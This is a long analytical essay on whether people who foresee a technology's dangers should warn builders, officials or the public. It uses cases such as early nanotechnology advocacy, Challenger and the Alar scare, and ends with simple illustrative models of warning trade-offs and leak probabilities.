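# Should technologists be warned about the risks of a powerful technology before the public is?

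## The choice of whom to warn

Scientists and engineers sometimes foresee the dangers of a technology years before anyone can build it, and they then have to decide whom to tell. Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler faced that decision after they came to believe, as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that machines could one day build things with every atom in a chosen place, an idea they called nanotechnology. Peterson told Robert Wiblin (2017), in *Christine Peterson on the ’80s futurist movement*, that they expected great benefits for medicine and the environment but feared that armies would use the same machines to attack. They set out to publicise both prospects instead of going into a laboratory to build the machines. Drexler wrote a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), and Peterson spent about five years in a job she took for the money so that the book could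 appear. In 1986 the two also founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that, according to MIT Technology Review, was meant to organise discussion of the technical and social implications.

Someone who sees risks in a powerful technology has to decide whether to warn the people who could build it before warning everyone else, and whether to warn anyone else at all. Warning only the builders may lead to safer designs, or it may persuade them that the technology is worth building quickly. Telling legislators and newspapers as well may bring rules that everyone needs, or it may bring rules before anyone knows what they should forbid.

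### Audiences and options

Technologists are the scientists, engineers, founders and funders who could build the technology or make it safer. Policymakers are the legislators, ministers and officials who can fund it, restrict it or ban it. The public is everyone else, including most of the people the technology could harm.

Policymakers and the public are separate audiences, because either can act without the other. Officials can classify a line of research after a confidential briefing without voters hearing of it, and shoppers can refuse a product without any new law. But a warning to one audience usually reaches the other. Drexler wrote for general readers, and a writer for The New Atlantis judged that members of Congress seemed to have his version of nanotechnology in mind when they voted billions for federal research. If this commentator's impression is right, a book for the public reached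 policymakers, who then became funders and so, in part, technologists themselves. Fears circulated too, and *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, noted that Prince Charles had expressed concern about "grey goo", the name for self-copying machines that spread out of control, and that the debate had reached Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002).

In practice, officials also cannot easily keep a warning to themselves. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, says that to control a risk, a government needs the ability to build political support as well as technical competence, administrative capacity and legal authority. An official who learns of a danger in private and wants to restrict it will therefore usually have to explain why to other people.

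Organisers can keep expert and public discussions separate for a while. According to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, its research conferences of 1989 and 1991 were open only to invited scientists, and in 1992 it gathered entrepreneurs, policymakers, students and investors from three continents for a general conference. By then, *Engines of Creation* had been on sale for six years, so restricting invitations had limited who joined the discussions but had little effect on who could learn about the technology.

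A person who foresees a danger has four options. Silence means telling nobody, not even the people building the technology. A narrow warning tells technologists about the risk without seeking the attention of policymakers or the public. It need not be secret. A talk at a technical conference counts if the speaker does not seek press coverage. A broad warning tells technologists, policymakers and the public at about the same time, as *Engines of Creation* did. A staged warning tells a small expert group first, with a plan to tell everyone later. It differs from a narrow warning only in having that plan, so an outsider might not be able to tell them apart in the early months.

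Carroll (2001), in *Nanotech's Dark Side Debated in the Aftershock of Sept. 11*, reported that in the 1980s Drexler considered keeping his thoughts to himself. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who had earlier worked on cryptography, told Carroll that Drexler and his colleagues decided against it because somebody else would have developed the technology anyway, perhaps with worse intentions. The physicist Richard Feynman had described building things atom by atom in a 1959 talk, which gives this argument some support because it shows that the idea was open to others. Yet by Peterson's own account the scientific community had not taken it up, and more than two decades passed before Drexler did. Silence might therefore have delayed the technology, although nobody can say for how long.

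### What "better" could mean

Each option may change the technology's trajectory, meaning how fast it develops, in what direction, under what rules and under whose control. Judging which trajectory is better requires a standard, and there are at least four to consider.

The most obvious aim of a warning is to reduce harm, from accidents as well as from deliberate misuse. Another is to preserve the technology's benefits, since people also die when a medicine arrives ten years late. A third is to produce well-aimed rules, which restrict the dangerous activity and leave the rest alone. Local bans can fail to do this. According to the Foresight Institute's history, Drexler argued that they would not stop a technology of great commercial and military value, and would drive the work underground or offshore.

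The last standard, a fair say for those who bear the risk, has a long history in the study of technology. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe the British scholar David Collingridge's work as an effort to give people usually left out of decisions some influence over the direction of innovation. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a pattern that helps explain why this influence is wanted. The benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete and immediate and to go to particular people, while the harms tend to come later, by surprise, and to fall on everyone. Technologists are therefore likely to be well represented among those who benefit, and the public among those who are harmed.

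These standards can conflict. A private warning to a few engineers might produce a safer design than any public debate would have, but the people who live with the remaining risk would have had no say in it. A public debate might give everyone a voice and still end in a law that forbids a medical use and overlooks the technology's use as a weapon. How to judge these cases depends largely on whether a fair say matters in itself or only because it tends to produce safer decisions. Someone who thinks it matters in itself will see a drawback in a narrow warning however much the warning reduces accidents.

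### How a warning can do damage

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. His everyday example is a burglar who learns when a family will be home and where it keeps its money. Convergence Analysis, a research group, adds that a hazard is a risk and not a certain harm, so a paper about a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. Many information hazards are trivial, such as giving away the end of a film.

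Warnings about future technologies rarely contain blueprints, so the more relevant danger is often an attention hazard, the risk created by drawing attention to a dangerous idea, even one already known. Bostrom argues that a person who wants to do harm must search among countless methods, and that public discussion of the worst ones shortens the search. Similarly, a thief could find the one house in a street with a broken window latch by trying them all, but he would find it faster if he heard a neighbour complain about the latch in the pub.

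Trying to keep quiet can have the same effect if someone notices. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He catalogued such hazards but expressly declined to estimate how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of information. The existence of such hazards is therefore not an argument for silence in any particular case.

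A warning may also do damage by leading to premature control, meaning rules made before anyone understands the technology or its risk well enough to aim them. A school that bans a new toy the week it appears, before the teachers have seen how a child could get hurt with it, is guessing at what to forbid. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that early regulation may lock in the first designs, discourage experiments and protect existing companies, because regulators have to settle on answers while the questions are still changing. He is an advocate who calls his article a defence of doing less, so his account is useful for understanding how early rules fail but much less useful for judging how often they do.

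A control is crude if it blocks much harmless activity or misses the dangerous part. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is an example. As The Independent recounts, Parliament passed it with heavy traction engines in mind, after lobbying by the railways and the operators of horse-drawn carriages. It set speed limits of four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of the vehicle. Light motor cars later fell under the same law. Motor Sport's *red flag* article points out that Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, not in 1896 as the popular story has it. The 1896 change raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour. The lawmakers of 1865 knew what a traction engine was, so the rule may not have been premature for traction engines, but it was crude for the cars that came later.

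An early rule is also not always premature. People need to know only enough to aim the rule, which is sometimes very little. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) uses the example of border closures in a pandemic, which work best before the disease has spread, when governments still know little about it. By the time they know more, closing the border may achieve nothing.

A broad warning can also be given without asking for early rules. Fifteen years after *Engines of Creation*, Peterson told Carroll that nobody could know what regulations the technology would need until it came closer to reality, and Merkle thought it was too early even to debate which research should be secret.

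### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for better knowledge makes a technology harder to control. Collingridge described this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in a 1980 book. A technology is easiest to steer early, when its effects are least known. By the time they are known, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling).

Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's own example, the motor car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today anyone can see these effects, but change is difficult because technologies grow to depend on one another, and altering one means altering many. Change also becomes politically harder, because the longer a technology has been in use,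 the more people have an interest in keeping it as it is.

A warning is meant to supply the missing knowledge while change is still easy, but the same dilemma applies to the warning. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) argues that ethical advice may come too soon, when it is too speculative to rely on, or too late to have any influence. Drexler wrote decades before any working machine existed, so he clearly risked warning too soon.

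Scholars disagree about how much the dilemma rules out. Croy objects that ignorance comes in degrees. A person in 1990 could not foresee everything about the electric car, but could forecast its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* draws a similar conclusion from forty years of environmental regulation. New machines often do harm in familiar ways, such as through smoke and chemical waste, which chemists understand even when the machine itself is unfamiliar. The article concludes that the tension between knowledge and control is real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. It counts dangers that work through a newly identified mechanism among the harder cases. A machine that copies itself seems to be one of these.

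*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge himself thought the dilemma could be overcome. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct and keeping several technical options open. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two related solutions: flexible rules that change as understanding improves, and early study of the futures a technology might bring. Croy objects, with good reason, that flexibility costs money and that nobody can tell how much of it is worth buying in the early days, when it is supposed to be most valuable.

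### Why the evidence is indirect

Wiblin pointed out to Peterson that atomically precise manufacturing had still not arrived, and suggested that some of her early work might have been wasted or premature. She answered that she wished she knew. The decision to publicise the technology could not be repeated or compared with a world in which she and Drexler had kept quiet or gone into the laboratory, so she said anyone could have only a gut feeling about it.

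All such warnings are hard to judge without knowing what would have happened if a different audience had been told, and this can't be observed because each technology is developed only once. If no disaster follows a warning, the reason may be that people listened, or that the technology was harder to build than the person who gave the warning thought.

Researchers have several partial substitutes for the missing control. They can use models to find the conditions under which a warning would backfire, given stated assumptions about builders, rivals and regulators, but not to establish whether the real world meets those conditions. Case studies document who told whom and what happened next, but historians must judge what would have happened otherwise. Statistical studies can estimate the average effect of many similar events, such as accidents or the publication of software flaws, but are of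 little use for an event that has happened only once. Surveys record what people believe and say they would support, which may differ from what they would do. Experiments that randomly assign people different warnings can isolate the effect of the warning itself, but usually involve volunteers with little at stake and cover a much shorter time than a technology takes to develop.

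## The argument for telling only technologists, and its objections

The argument for a narrow warning has six premises:

1. Technologists can reduce the risk, and will do so if someone tells them about it.
2. The warning will prompt more safety work than dangerous building.
3. A public warning would bring premature or crude control.
4. That control would do more harm than any good rules the public warning also brought.
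5. The person giving the warning can keep it narrow.
6. Keeping it narrow is morally permissible.

Premises 1 and 2 support a narrow warning over silence, and premises 3 and 4 support it over a broad warning. The argument also needs premises 5 and 6, because a narrow warning is of little use if everyone soon hears it, and nobody should give one if it wrongs the people left out.

Someone can find each premise plausible and still reasonably doubt the conclusion. If each of the six premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 26%. This figure is rough because the premises are probably not independent.

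### Technologists can and will reduce the risk

Technologists can change a design directly. Even if a legislator requires a safer machine, an engineer has to work out how to build it. Engineers can also start before any law exists, while the design is still easy to change.

Some technologists take danger seriously. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes a crisis he had after several years of working on artificial intelligence. He considered changing careers, becoming an activist and taking his book about neural networks offline. He decided that these steps would be short-sighted unless he studied the problem more deeply, and wrote a long essay instead. His account is evidence that a technologist can care deeply about a risk and still not know what to do about it.

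Other technologists have reasons not to examine risks closely. *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017) is a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. In it, Maynard, who studies risk at Arizona State University, argued that organisations tend to define risk in ways that suit them. He gave the hypothetical example of a company that truthfully calls a very expensive drug low-risk because it has few side effects, ignoring the people who cannot afford it. Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, added that innovators often have to decide quickly, while the effects of a technology like the motor car build up over decades.

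Even technologists who understand a danger and speak up may not be the ones who decide. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, recount the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing its seven crew. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned his managers about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, with a forecast below freezing, he and four colleagues concluded that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed and formally recommended a delay. NASA officials objected on a conference call, and the managers then overruled their engineers.

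This narrow warning went from the people who knew most about the failed part to the people who could have stopped the launch. The two groups also judged the danger very differently. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the NASA engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put the risk at about one in 100.

We can't tell from one disaster how often managers ignore engineers, because the launches that engineers delayed are much less famous. But the case is a good reason to distinguish between technologists who understand a risk and technologists who control the budget. Price and Connelly think that good institutions protect expert knowledge from budget pressure. They argue that hospital managers should not have the power to overrule consultants on critical care. Someone giving a narrow warning might therefore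 do better to tell funders and managers as well as engineers, although funders and managers usually have more to lose from a delay.

Competition makes restraint harder still. A company that spends an extra year on safety tests may lose its customers to a rival that does not, and the dangerous product will reach the market anyway. Restraint can sometimes serve a competitor's own interests, however. Bostrom considers a country with a large lead in military technology. If it cannot keep its weapons secret for more than about one generation of development, inventing the next generation sooner will only mean that its rivals get it sooner too, so the country may be safer going slowly. This reasoning works only for a leader who is confident of staying ahead, and most competitors are not.

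Warning every competitor at once might help, since they could all agree to wait. But each would have to trust the others, and companies have few ways to punish a rival that cheats without a customer, funder or government to do it for them. The premise is most plausible when the safer design costs little, when few groups can build the technology, or when an accident would harm the builders too.

### Safety work and dangerous building

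Warning technologists gives them a reason to be careful, but it also reveals to them that something powerful may be possible. Those who favour telling them anyway often appeal to differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, credits Bostrom with the principle and traces the practice back to the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states, and developed defensive warfare and taught it to cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

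Sandberg describes three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology modifies the harmful one, for example by capturing a power station's carbon emissions. A defensive technology protects people from the harmful one, and a substitute does the harmful technology's job with less risk. The order of inventions can matter a great deal. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the opposite order would have prevented the massive epidemics that followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas.

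If order matters this much, it makes sense to warn the people who decide what to work on next. A scientist who hears of a danger ten years early can, at least in principle, spend those years developing a defence, such as a vaccine, which voters cannot do.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then existential risk researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, question how anyone could reliably tell which of several technologies that do not exist yet will turn out to be the dangerous ones. They also doubt that speeding up some technologies and slowing down others worldwide would be easier than banning the dangerous ones. The mathematician John von Neumann had a related worry in 1955. He wrote, in a passage that Nielsen quotes, that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs".

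Von Neumann's claim is probably too strong as a general rule. A smoke alarm, for example, is not much use to an arsonist. Engineers can also foresee some of the ways one technology depends on another. As Sandberg points out, Emanuel Swedenborg observed in 1714 that flying machines would need a motor powerful enough for its weight, almost two centuries before anyone built one. The objection is stronger when developing a defence requires building part of the weapon, as when researchers make a new germ to test a vaccine against it.

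Warning only technologists also has the drawback that they are the people most able to build the technology. Bostrom uses the term "idea hazard" for a general idea that creates a risk even without a detailed plan, because a suitably prepared developer can work out the details. A broad warning mostly avoids this drawback, since most members of the public could not do that.

Whether this matters depends on how close technologists already were to the idea. If several laboratories are pursuing it, another conversation about its dangers will add little to what they can do and may make them more cautious. Merkle gives a similar reason for not keeping quiet about nanotechnology. But some inventions are what Sandberg calls "sleeping beauties", which people could have made long before anyone put in the effort. His example is the semaphore, a system for sending messages over long distances by visual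 signals. Warning technologists about a dangerous invention of this kind could prompt them to build it.

Deciding how much detail to give is similarly difficult. Nielsen explains that sceptics reasonably ask for a concrete account of how a catastrophe would happen, but most people who could write one hesitate to share it in case it helps someone cause one. A small meeting partly solves this, because the speaker can give trusted experts details that would be reckless to publish. Small meetings may also attract better researchers. Bostrom notes that serious academics avoid subjects popular with cranks for fear of looking foolish, so turning a technology's risks into a public sensation may drive away researchers who could make it safer.

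### Public alarm and bad rules

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, gives the most developed account of how public warnings lead to bad rules. It starts from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Reading about a shark attack, for instance, makes people think sharks are more dangerous.

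An availability cascade begins when people express a fear and others hear it. Those who know little about the subject reasonably assume that the people around them know more, and adopt the same belief. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they do not want to seem callous. The fear then appears to have more support than it really has. Newspapers report it more often, examples come to mind more easily, and still more people believe it. Activists, companies and officials can start the process deliberately, and Kuran and Sunstein call those who do so "availability entrepreneurs".

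Their account of Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples, comes close to a test of a deliberately broad warning. In 1989, the manufacturer was halfway through a two-year study, which had found more tumours in rodents given high doses of a substance in Alar. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated from these early results that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. It set out to repeat its message through so many outlets that ordinary consumers could not avoid it, and the television programme *60 Minutes* illustrated the story with a skull and crossbones over an apple.

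The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the evidence and estimated the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000. By the time it published the first estimate, shops had stopped selling apples and schools had stopped serving them. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States before the EPA banned it, so in this case pressure from frightened shoppers achieved most of what a law would have. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that David Rall and Philip Landrigan defended the science behind the warning.

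In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Adam Thierer (2013) describes a similar pattern in reactions to new media. A technopanic is an intense public, political and academic response to a technology, especially to its use by the young. It typically depends on threat inflation, or creating more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. Thierer sets out the usual reasoning in three steps: violent video games will make children violent; if we allow the games, there will be violence; therefore we should not allow them. Each step can fail, because the evidence for the link may be weak, children differ, and parents have options other than a ban. Earlier generations had much the same argument about dime novels, comic books and films.

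These accounts are convincing about what can happen, but they are weak evidence about what share of public warnings end in panic. Kuran and Sunstein say they chose their examples for how well they illustrate the phenomenon. They also say that campaigns of this kind often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and that the same facts can produce a panic or no reaction at all, depending on the first reports. The idea that public warnings cause panics also appeals to people with an interest in avoiding regulation. The technology investor Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls Kuran and Sunstein's paper the most important he has come across in 20 years, and Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, call recent warnings about artificial intelligence a technopanic. Their interests do not make them wrong, but a funder who dismisses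 a warning as a panic may have the same conflict of interest as a company that defines its own risks.

Kuran and Sunstein, and Thierer, do not recommend hiding risks from the public either. Kuran and Sunstein propose peer review of the science behind new rules, cost-benefit analysis of those rules, and a public website with reliable figures about risks. Thierer prefers education to regulation. Both approaches require somebody to tell the public about the risk, but more accurately.

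Their examples may also not apply well to a technology that does not exist yet. Alar was on apples that people had in their kitchens. A distant danger has no victims for people to remember, so a cascade about it may be harder to start, unless a novel or a film gives people images of the danger.

Some early rules have also been well targeted. In 1995, governments agreed a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which Sandberg quotes, it was the first time since 1868 that countries had banned a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. The ban is narrow enough that lasers for eye surgery remain legal. Another of Sandberg's examples, the 1977 convention against using changes in the weather as a weapon, is harder to judge. Cremer and Kemp say it apparently ended most research in the area, but Sandberg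 points out that the technology was limited and unreliable anyway.

Crude control can also start without the public. Cremer and Kemp argue that mass panic in disasters is largely a myth, but that elites do panic. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which gave the government sweeping powers of detention and surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments had more emergency powers available, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This correlation may have other explanations. Still, an official who learns of a danger late and acts in a hurry may write a bad rule even without pressure from voters.

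Public warnings therefore sometimes lead to premature or crude rules. But the argument for warning technologists alone holds only if such rules are likely enough, or bad enough, to outweigh the good a public warning would do.

### Whether bad rules outweigh good ones

Suppose a public warning had a 90% chance of producing a crude rule that causes ten deaths a year by delaying a medicine, and a 10% chance of producing a good rule that saves 200 lives a year. On average, the warning would cause nine deaths a year and prevent 20, so it would be worth giving even though it would probably lead to a bad rule. Anyone who argues against warning the public therefore has to consider how large the two effects are as well as how likely they are.

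Bad rules can probably do a lot of harm, because only law-abiding people obey them. For example, according to Sandberg, recreational drugs are still widely produced and used after decades of enforcement, and the clearest result of banning them seems to have been a drastic reduction in scientific research on them. This control was crude, since it blocked useful work and failed to prevent much of the harm. Researchers are easier to deter than smugglers because they depend on grants, employers and a good reputation, all of which they can lose under a ban.

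Kuran and Sunstein argue that bad rules can also last long after scientists have discredited the evidence for them, because nobody gains by being the first to question them in public. *Precautions against What?* (Sunstein, 2005) argues that it is impossible to be cautious about everything, because every precaution creates some hazard of its own. After a TWA airliner crashed in 1996, the American government quickly adopted expensive new airport security measures, although none of the evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile. Kuran and Sunstein estimate the total cost at more than $6 billion, and warn that the measures may have caused deaths by persuading some travellers to drive, which is much more dangerous than flying. They wrote this two years before the hijackings of September 2001. The 1996 measures did not prevent those attacks, but few people would now say that the government had worried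 too much about terrorism on aircraft, so experts can be wrong about which fears the public has exaggerated.

The most important reply is that good laws take years to prepare, and some of the preparation has to be public. Officials must learn what to measure and how to inspect it, companies and campaigners need time to point out mistakes in a draft, and voters must understand why they should bear the cost. If nobody outside the industry hears of a danger until the first accident, all of this will have to happen in a few weeks.

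Kuran and Sunstein's own theory is a reason to take this seriously, because it holds that a cascade usually starts with a striking event. The commission that the White House set up after the TWA crash recommended its security measures 45 days later, and President Clinton signed most of them into law within a month. Keeping a real danger quiet does not prevent a panic, and may only postpone the public's first thoughts about the danger until people are least likely to be calm.

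Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State where residents discovered in the 1970s that they were living beside more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, organised a campaign that reached national television, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up such sites, at an initial cost of $1.6 billion over five years. Kuran and Sunstein consider this a costly mistake, because the studies available to them in 1999 had not shown that the waste posed a significant risk to anyone. But they also report that the EPA had been drafting a law on abandoned waste before the publicity began, and that the publicity was crucial to its passage. It is not obvious that a private warning to chemical companies or a private briefing for officials would have produced both the bill and the votes to pass it.

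How much weight each kind of mistake deserves also depends on the stakes. In an example Price and Connelly borrow from the philosopher Heather Douglas, emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Criminal courts do the opposite, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Someone who foresees a small or reversible harm can reasonably worry more about bad rules, but someone who foresees a catastrophe should accept a much higher chance of an unnecessary rule, provided the rule would reduce the danger.

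This premise is therefore the hardest to defend as a general claim. It is reasonable for a technology whose benefits are large and whose accidents people can learn from, such as most of the information technology Thierer discusses, but much less reasonable for one whose first accident could be irreversible.

### Keeping a warning narrow

A narrow warning need not be secret, and most technical meetings attract little outside attention. Governments that want real secrecy can sometimes get it. Under the American Invention Secrecy Act of 1952, officials can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security. According to Sandberg, the system appears to have kept technologies out of the public domain, although it also reduced later inventions based on them, even after officials had lifted the orders. Secrecy was less effective for nuclear weapons.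 Their general principles proved impossible to keep secret, and control over materials and equipment, together with political pressure, slowed their spread instead. A warning about a future technology is much more like a general principle than a patent application. The person giving it has no legal power to keep anyone quiet, and the chance that everyone stays silent falls with every person told.

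If the warning leaks, the attempt to contain it may draw extra attention to the danger, as the ban on *Spycatcher* drew attention to the book. People may also conclude that the experts were protecting themselves.

Love Canal partly illustrates how quickly trust can disappear. According to Kuran and Sunstein, neither the state nor the federal government tried to reassure residents when the first stories appeared, probably because officials feared that reassurance would only create distrust. When the local health department later cited studies that had found no sign of leukaemia, it gave residents figures without explaining them. Gibbs and her associates dismissed the technical explanations as "a bunch of baloney", and people who questioned the prevailing view were accused of helping a cover-up. The officials had mostly been slow and unclear, rather than concealing a known danger. If silence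 and bad explanations can do this much damage, people would probably lose even more trust if they discovered a deliberate decision not to tell them. News of the concealment could also spread in a cascade alongside news of the danger.

A careful person can limit this damage by answering questions truthfully, recording who was told and why, and setting a date for a wider announcement. Setting a date means that technologists are warned first and the public later. This is probably the best response to the problem, but anyone who adopts it concedes that a warning can be expected to stay among technologists only for a time.

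### Whether it is permissible

The philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a test for cases like this in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). An action that affects other people's rights is wrong, he argued, if it could succeed only if the principle behind it stayed secret. For example, a shopkeeper's plan to overcharge customers who look rich fails the test because it wouldn't work if those customers knew about it.

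An engineer might tell only other engineers about a danger because she thinks the public would demand foolish rules. If she announced this plan, people would want to know what the danger was, and the rules she hoped to avoid might follow. Her plan works only if nobody outside the field knows about it, so it seems to fail the test.

She might pass Kant's test if she had a different reason. Suppose she shares the details of a possible weapon only with people who can build a defence, until the defence is ready. She could announce this policy without giving away the details, and many of the people at risk would probably support it. Voters can similarly approve of police informants without knowing who the informants are. Narrow warnings are therefore much more likely to pass the test if they aim to prevent misuse than if they aim to prevent regulation. That is a serious problem for the argument,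 since its main reason for leaving the public out is to avoid bad rules.

The engineer could reply that voters might openly agree to let experts examine new dangers first, because they know they sometimes panic. Kuran and Sunstein suggest something similar, shielding civil servants from sudden public demands. But voters would have chosen that arrangement and could end it. An engineer who decides by herself doesn't have their permission. Kant also thought an action could pass his test and still be wrong, because a sufficiently powerful ruler can announce an injustice and carry it out anyway.

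Cremer and Kemp raise a different objection, that it is unfair and unsafe for a small, unrepresentative group to make decisions about risks that everyone bears. They are writing about the study of existential risk, where most research takes place at a few elite universities with money from a few very rich donors, but the point applies to any private circle of technologists. People disagree about which risks are worth taking for which benefits, and expertise in engineering does not settle these disagreements. Cremer and Kemp also expect larger and more varied groups to make fewer mistakes, and cite theoretical work in which diverse groups of problem-solvers did better than more uniform groups whose members were individually more accurate. It is less certain that this holds for a new technology that most of the group has never heard of.

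The school of thought called responsible innovation takes the same view of engineering in general. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out its best-known framework in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013). They ask innovators to anticipate the effects of their work, reflect on their own assumptions, include other people in the discussion, and change course when there is reason to. Warning only technologists may help them anticipate effects, but it leaves most people out of the discussion. James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis had already argued in *See-through Science* (2004) that public engagement should move "upstream", to the early stages of research, when people can still influence what scientists develop. Later consultations tend to cover only whether a finished product is safe enough.

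The school also makes the practical argument that outsiders know things technologists do not, which may persuade people who care little about fairness for its own sake. Stilgoe told the Future of Life Institute that engineers like to treat the safety of self-driving cars as a problem for an algorithm, which may be adequate on the sunny, well-organised roads of Arizona but would not be in central London. He also thinks car makers could have anticipated some of the harm cars did if they had talked to regulators and civil society early. Maynard added that companies that ignore the public tend to face its opposition later.

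One difficulty with early public engagement is that people cannot say much about a technology they have never seen. Maynard admits that predictions about the future are always wrong. Stilgoe answers that the purpose is to prepare for several possible futures, which does not require predicting the right one. This is a good answer for most technologies, but it is less convincing where the discussion itself could help someone do harm, because the people early engagement is supposed to include are also the people who would be harmed. They could reasonably prefer to hear about the danger a year later if the delay made them safer, but they could hardly be expected to prefer never hearing about it.

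### Evidence that would test the premises

The first three premises and the fifth are empirical. The fourth is partly empirical, because researchers can measure the effects of rules but must also decide how to weigh, for example, a delayed medicine against the public's loss of a say in the decision.

To find out whether technologists act on warnings, researchers would need to follow technologists who received them and record what changed in their designs and budgets. The sample would have to include warnings that nobody remembers, since famous failures like Challenger are not typical. Comparing technologists who had money at stake with those who didn't would show how much conflicts of interest matter.

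To measure how a warning changes the balance between safety work and dangerous building, researchers would need to compare the projects, spending and publications of each kind before and after it, and track the same figures over the same period for a similar technology that nobody warned about. The figures would leave out secret projects, so the balance would probably look better than it is.

To test whether public warnings lead to bad rules, researchers would need a list of warnings that includes those the public ignored. They could then ask how many led to a law, how soon, and whether experts later considered the law well targeted. Experiments on public reactions can help explain the results, but they don't show that frightening people leads to laws. To weigh the harm of the rules against the good, researchers could compare countries that adopted a rule with similar countries that did not,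 and count accidents and lost benefits in both.

How long past private warnings stayed private is the natural measure of whether a warning can be confined to technologists. Warnings that never leaked are the hardest to find, so historians will tend to overestimate how often leaks happen. The effect of secrecy on trust is easier to study, because an experimenter can randomly tell some volunteers that scientists published a danger at once, and others that the scientists first kept it to themselves.

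Experiments cannot settle whether it is morally permissible to warn only technologists. Surveys could still show whether people would accept a public policy of warning experts first, and how long a delay they would tolerate. If most people rejected the policy, it would be much harder to claim that they had implicitly consented to a warning given only to experts.

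## Models of whom to tell

Whether a public warning does more good than harm depends on several probabilities and quantities, and a simple inequality shows how they combine. The inequality is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to real warnings.

### A break-even rule

Suppose someone foresees a danger and has decided to warn technologists, but is unsure whether to tell policymakers and the public as well. Five quantities matter:

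- H, the expected harm if nobody acts
- s, the chance that the warned technologists prevent the harm on their own
- g, the chance that public attention adds effective control where the technologists fail
- c, the chance that public attention brings crude control
- B, the benefit that crude control would destroy

H and B have to be in the same unit, such as lives. After a narrow warning, the expected loss is (1 − s) × H, because the harm happens only if the technologists fail. After a broad warning, public control gives a second chance of preventing it, so this loss falls to (1 − s) × (1 − g) × H, but crude control adds an expected loss of c × B. A broad warning is therefore better when

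(1 − s) × g × H > c × B

Suppose that H is 100 and B is 40, that technologists have a 30% chance of preventing the harm, and that public attention has a 20% chance of adding effective control and a 30% chance of bringing crude control. The left side is 0.7 × 0.2 × 100 = 14 and the right side is 0.3 × 40 = 12, so it is better to tell the public. If the technologists' chance of success is 50%, the left side falls to 10 and it is better not to. The answer changes at 40%, and probably no one could tell a 30% chance from a 50% chance for a technology that does not exist yet.

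The inequality leaves out a lot. In it, s doesn't depend on who else hears the warning, although engineers might take more care when journalists are watching, or might become defensive and share less. It also omits the value of giving the people at risk a fair say. And it only compares a broad warning with a narrow one. Comparing a narrow warning with silence would require including the chance that the warning inspires technologists to build the dangerous thing.

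Public attention can also speed up a race. A government that reads about a dangerous machine in the newspapers may fund its own so as not to fall behind. If this attention raises the expected harm H by a fraction a, the left side falls by a × H. In the first example the broad warning is ahead by only 2, so it stops being better once attention raises the expected harm by more than 2%.

### Leaks

If n people hear a narrow warning and each has an independent chance q of leaking it, the chance that at least one of them does is

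1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 1%, the chance that at least one person leaks is about 10% in a group of ten and about 63% in a group of a hundred. Adding years raises the chance in the same way as adding people. If the 1% is a yearly chance, a group of ten that has to keep quiet for ten years also has about a 63% chance of a leak.

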